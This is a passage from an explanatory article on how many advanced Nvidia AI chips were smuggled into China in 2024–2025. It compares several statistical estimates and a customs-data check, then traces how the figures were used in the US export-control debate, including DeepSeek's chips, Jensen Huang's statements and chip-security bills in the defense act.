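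The two sides are not fully independent. Five cases appear in both lists, but they total only about 9,200 H100e, or 3 percent of the alleged total. The possible overlap between the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report behind the higher sales limit for 2025 matters more. Most of the diversion evidence still comes from two large cases that were not used in the 2024 vendor counts, so the agreement between the sides is some evidence that the estimates are right, but not enough to justify quite so narrow a range. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, although its own diversion estimate leaves a 5 percent chance that it is below 180,000.

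### ChinaTalk's estimate and the choice of unit

The other estimate for 2025 comes from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. He ran a similar simulation and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with an interval of 176,000 to 565,000. His median was 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, which raised it by 30 percent. Epoch AI dates the estimate to April 2025, but that must be a mistake, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* discusses the indictment.

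For 2024, ChinaTalk took the 140,000 chips from Grunewald and Fist and counted each one as an H100, which brought its total for the two years to 452,000 H100e. It calculated the interval for that total, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the two years' lower bounds and adding their upper bounds. That would be right only if the estimates for both years were too high or too low together. If their errors are unrelated, a 90 percent interval should be narrower.

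Epoch AI has put the three estimates side by side, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
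| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The 378,000 chips are Epoch AI's own attempt to add the 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist to the 2025 figure from ChinaTalk.

Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025 is 23 percent higher than the older model's in chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. It assumes that about 83 percent of the 2024 chips were Hoppers, compared with 67 percent in the older model, which has a larger share of A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells. The evidence favors this newer mix. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available chip on the black market, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025.

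Chip counts are easy to confuse with H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure computing power. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of "over 450,000" chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. That could be Epoch AI's 466,000 chips, but it also matches ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e.

The three estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on the 2025 model and rely on the Supermicro case. If the average vendor sells far fewer chips than Grunewald and Fist assumed, all three estimates are too high.

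### A check from customs data

Researchers can also estimate smuggling from customs data, which does not depend on the vendor counts or the list of alleged cases. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but have much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials.

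At $35,000 to $50,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy 60,000 to 86,000 chips. That is 13 to 18 percent of Epoch AI's total for the two years, a plausible share for one of several routes, but it would be hard to reconcile with a total of 15,000 a year. However, two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and a customs category for servers doesn't specify which chips they contain.

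### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power China acquired for training AI models in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For inference, or running finished models, the range was 1 to 30 percent, with a median of 6 percent. They compared smuggled chips with Huawei's Ascend chips and about a million lawfully imported H20s. Smuggled chips are a smaller share of the inference total because the H20's fast memory makes it much more useful for inference than for training.

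Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and at the top of its interval, smuggled chips would be the majority. The day after publishing the estimate, Epoch AI added it to its public data on who owns the world's AI chips, so the total for China in that data also depends on the detection rate.

ChinaTalk arrives at a smaller share, partly because it also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

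| Source of computing power | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

Without remote access, the smuggled share would be 25 percent. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. This supports the overall total but is weak evidence about the smuggled figure, because doubling that figure would raise the total only to 3.3 million, well within the 1.8 to 4.8 million that ChinaTalk considers likely.

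In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's medians imply a similar share, 52 percent, but more than two-thirds of that is remote access. Lawful sales of the H200 have not changed these shares much so far. Grunewald estimates them at about 40,000 chips, which come to only a twelfth of the H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

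## How have the numbers been used in the US policy debate?

Chip counts became a political matter in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released V3 and R1, which appeared to rival the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent in a day. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, reported that critics of export controls took the models as evidence that the controls weren't working. Some thought the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less. Others suspected that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted, which would mean that the rules were sound but poorly enforced. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which chips DeepSeek had and when it bought them.

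### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek itself mentioned only 10,000 A100s, bought before the controls, and said it had trained V3 on H800s. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the number of H800s used for V3 at 2,048. Nvidia said DeepSeek's breakthrough fully complied with US export restrictions (Saleem, *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*).

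Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, told CNBC his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls (quoted in Zafar, *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*).

At the end of the month, the research firm SemiAnalysis published its own estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It believed that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100", including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that SemiAnalysis counted the other 30,000 as H20s, and says the H100s came from the gray market. The article suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation.

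| Chip | Number | H100e | Could DeepSeek have bought it lawfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |

On these figures, DeepSeek could have bought five out of every six of its chips lawfully. The H100s make up a larger share of its computing power, about 36 percent, because an H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's speed. If Wang was right, DeepSeek had five times as many contraband chips as SemiAnalysis estimated.

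A lawful purchase of 10,000 H800s is plausible. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when it could still sell the H800 there. At around $30,000 each, 10,000 H800s would make up only about 3 percent of those sales.

The H100s are less certain. Patel and colleagues present the number as a belief and add that the chips are "geographically distributed to an extent". Using any H100s outside China would count as remote access. But if all 10,000 were in China, DeepSeek alone would have held as many smuggled chips as the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for all of China in 2024, although some could have arrived in 2023.

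V3 is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. If DeepSeek trained it on H800s, that shows BIS set its 2022 limits too loosely. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood this by December 2022, ten months before it acted. R1 is harder to judge because DeepSeek's paper doesn't disclose how much computing power it used. Patel and colleagues speculate that DeepSeek left this out to avoid revealing how many chips it had.

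In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Smugglers had allegedly installed the chips in data centers outside China, then dismantled the servers and shipped them in. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom" data centers and called the idea far-fetched, but said it pursued any tip it received. If the report is right, it is much better evidence of leakage than DeepSeek's V3 model, because DeepSeek could never have bought those chips legally.

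### How the hedges disappeared

Others soon repeated these claims more confidently than the people who first made them. Wang had described his "understanding", but The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that he had "confirmed that the startup is leveraging the banned H100 chips".

The House Select Committee on China dropped a hedge from its own report on DeepSeek. The committee announced the report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in April 2025 (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The report's summary said that DeepSeek "appears to be" powered by restricted Nvidia chips, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Nine days after the announcement, the committee wrote in its newsletter *The Select* (2025) that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. In a January 2026 letter to Commerce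 Secretary Howard Lutnick, it cited the same report for the claim that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China" (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

That last wording could be true even if nobody had smuggled anything, because DeepSeek could have bought its H800s before BIS restricted them. A reader of the letter would probably not realize this.

### The case for more enforcement

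Supporters of the controls use the estimates to argue for more staff, more inspections and better tracking. The Trump administration asked Congress for $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The $112 million increase would buy roughly 2,200 to 3,200 chips at the $35,000 to $50,000 each that buyers paid in the documented deals. American prosecutors have traced about $870 million of equipment to China in three cases, equivalent to some 17,000 to 25,000 chips at the same prices. These cases are therefore enough to support a larger budget without the statistical estimates, provided that extra staff would stop some of the shipments.

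The case for whistleblower rewards depends even less on the total number of chips smuggled. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants a share of the fines that BIS collects, so it would pay out little if there were little smuggling to report.

Location verification is a bigger step because it also affects lawful buyers. In one version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a short delay proves that the chip is nearby. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 for the round trip. A long delay is weaker evidence of location because a slow network can also cause it.

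The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to impose some such safeguard on advanced chips sent abroad. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), leaves the choice of method to the department, so periodic audits would be enough. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that a company expecting an inspection can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Replica servers, like those alleged in the Supermicro case, could also fool an audit. They would be less likely to fool a timing check, because a replica can't respond in place of a chip that has left the country.

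The case for a rule that covers every buyer depends partly on how many chips are smuggled. A few hundred a year, the best guess in 2023, would hardly justify such a rule. Tens of thousands probably would if the checks were cheap, and the court cases alone make a total of that size likely. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has announced it will require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

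### The case that controls are futile

Opponents cite the same leakage as proof that the controls can't work. *Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 paper by Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie, makes an early version of this argument. It describes the controls as permeable, but its main example is Tencent's use of H20s to power its Hunyuan-Large model, and those chips were legal for Tencent to buy at the time. Like V3, this example shows how much engineers can do with permitted chips and provides little evidence about smuggling.

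Leakage alone would make the controls futile only if smugglers supplied most of what Chinese companies wanted. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, and they are a majority only at the top of its interval. Prices are also evidence that the controls are not futile. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as anyone wanted, competition between them should have closed most of the gap between prices in China and abroad. But in 2024, a Chinese company got only seven chips for the money that bought ten elsewhere.

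Wang, whose claim opponents of the controls could cite, also said in the same interview that Chinese labs would be "limited by the chip controls" in future. A shortage of chips can hurt even a very efficient developer. Kahn reports that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued that companies with more chips can run more experiments and get better answers from a finished model.

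A weaker and more plausible version of the argument is that controls may slow Chinese companies while giving China's chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that restricting Nvidia's sales could give Huawei an opening, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). That could be true whether smugglers had moved 10,000 chips or a million, so the estimates can't show whether it is.

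### Would lawful sales displace smuggling?

Some people argue that if Nvidia could sell good chips to China, nobody would pay a smuggler. Legal sales would reduce smuggling, but they would reduce China's total computing power only if each legal chip replaced more than one smuggled chip of the same speed. If each replaced exactly one, the total would stay the same, but the US government would at least know who had the chips.

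Smugglers probably still brought large numbers of chips into China in 2024, even though Chinese companies could legally import H20s. This is discouraging for the idea that legal sales reduce smuggling, but the H20 was too slow to be a good substitute for the smuggled chips.

The H200 is a fairer test, but few have entered China legally. Even if each had replaced a smuggled chip, most of the smuggling would probably remain. Smugglers also offer Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H200 and which Nvidia can't sell in China. Faisal reports that Nvidia has now stopped selling the licensed H200s.

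The US government's 25 percent cut also reduces the price advantage. If Nvidia passed all of it on to buyers, a $35,000 chip would sell for about $47,000, close to what buyers in China paid smugglers in 2024. The real increase would be smaller, since part of the $35,000 pays for the rest of the server. Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025, before the H200 sales began, so it can't show whether those sales reduced smuggling.

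### What Nvidia and officials have said about the scale

In May 2025 the American AI developer Anthropic supported tighter controls and cited two smuggling cases, one of 70 graphics cards shipped with live lobsters and the other of 202 Intel processors under a fake pregnant belly. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026), although customs authorities had published photographs. Neither case is much help in estimating the scale of AI chip smuggling, and the Intel processors weren't AI chips.

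Later that month Huang said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, arguing that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and is easy to keep track of. Serrano (2026), in *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*, points out that this leaves out single chips and smaller servers. Weight also doesn't stop smugglers who ship by freight with false papers. At about the same time, Huang told reporters that export control "was a failure" (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*), but he denied the leakage that other opponents of the controls relied on in their arguments.

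US officials did not give a total either. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that server racks were too big to smuggle easily and simple to count. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress he estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia chips smuggled that year is 280,000, most of which would be faster than Huawei's. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about enforcement from the administration (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

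By October 2026, Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". It was responding to the discovery of 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, described in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The security firm that found the chips couldn't tell where they physically were. Thirty-two chips are a tiny share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, and all smuggled chips together may be a small share too, but they would still be significant if they supplied a third of China's computing power.

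Huang changed his position in December, during a scandal over his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials have linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He says he doesn't believe she is an intelligence asset, and Beijing calls the espionage allegations baseless. On 1 December the New York Times reported that companies tied to her and her family had nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in China. At eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips, roughly 1 percent of Epoch AI's total for 2025. The newspaper couldn't establish when the servers entered China.

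House members questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors that day, and accounts of his answers differ. The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that he had seen reports of smuggling and "did not deny it", but that he refused to say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said Huang now agreed that "some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China". In an Associated Press report carried by the Korea Times, Meeks refers to chips "not necessarily" made by Nvidia, but he names the company in his own written statement.

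Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed "sources of leakages" along a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. He also said he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. The reports don't give the month, so it is unclear whether he already knew this when he said there was no evidence.

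He gives no quantity in any of these reports. The concession matters politically, but it adds almost nothing to the estimates because defendants in two American cases had already pleaded guilty.

### The defense bill

Congress could now act on several proposals at once through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks announced that his AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate version. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to include three measures aimed at China. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach them. Politico called this a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures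 for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Faisal describes the three bills as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

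Only the Chip Security Act deals directly with smuggling. The ban on Blackwell sales would write into law a restriction that smugglers are already evading.

The measures still face opposition. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wants Congress to leave them out of the NDAA to avoid harming the American chip industry. A year earlier, Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. According to TechSpot, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had softened his stance on legislation against smuggling.

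As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the three bills but had not released the final text, and none was law. If the Chip Security Act keeps the deadline in the March version, the Commerce Department will have up to a year after enactment to impose the safeguards. The safeguards would apply to chips exported or changing hands abroad from then on, so smugglers could keep moving untracked chips through most of 2027.
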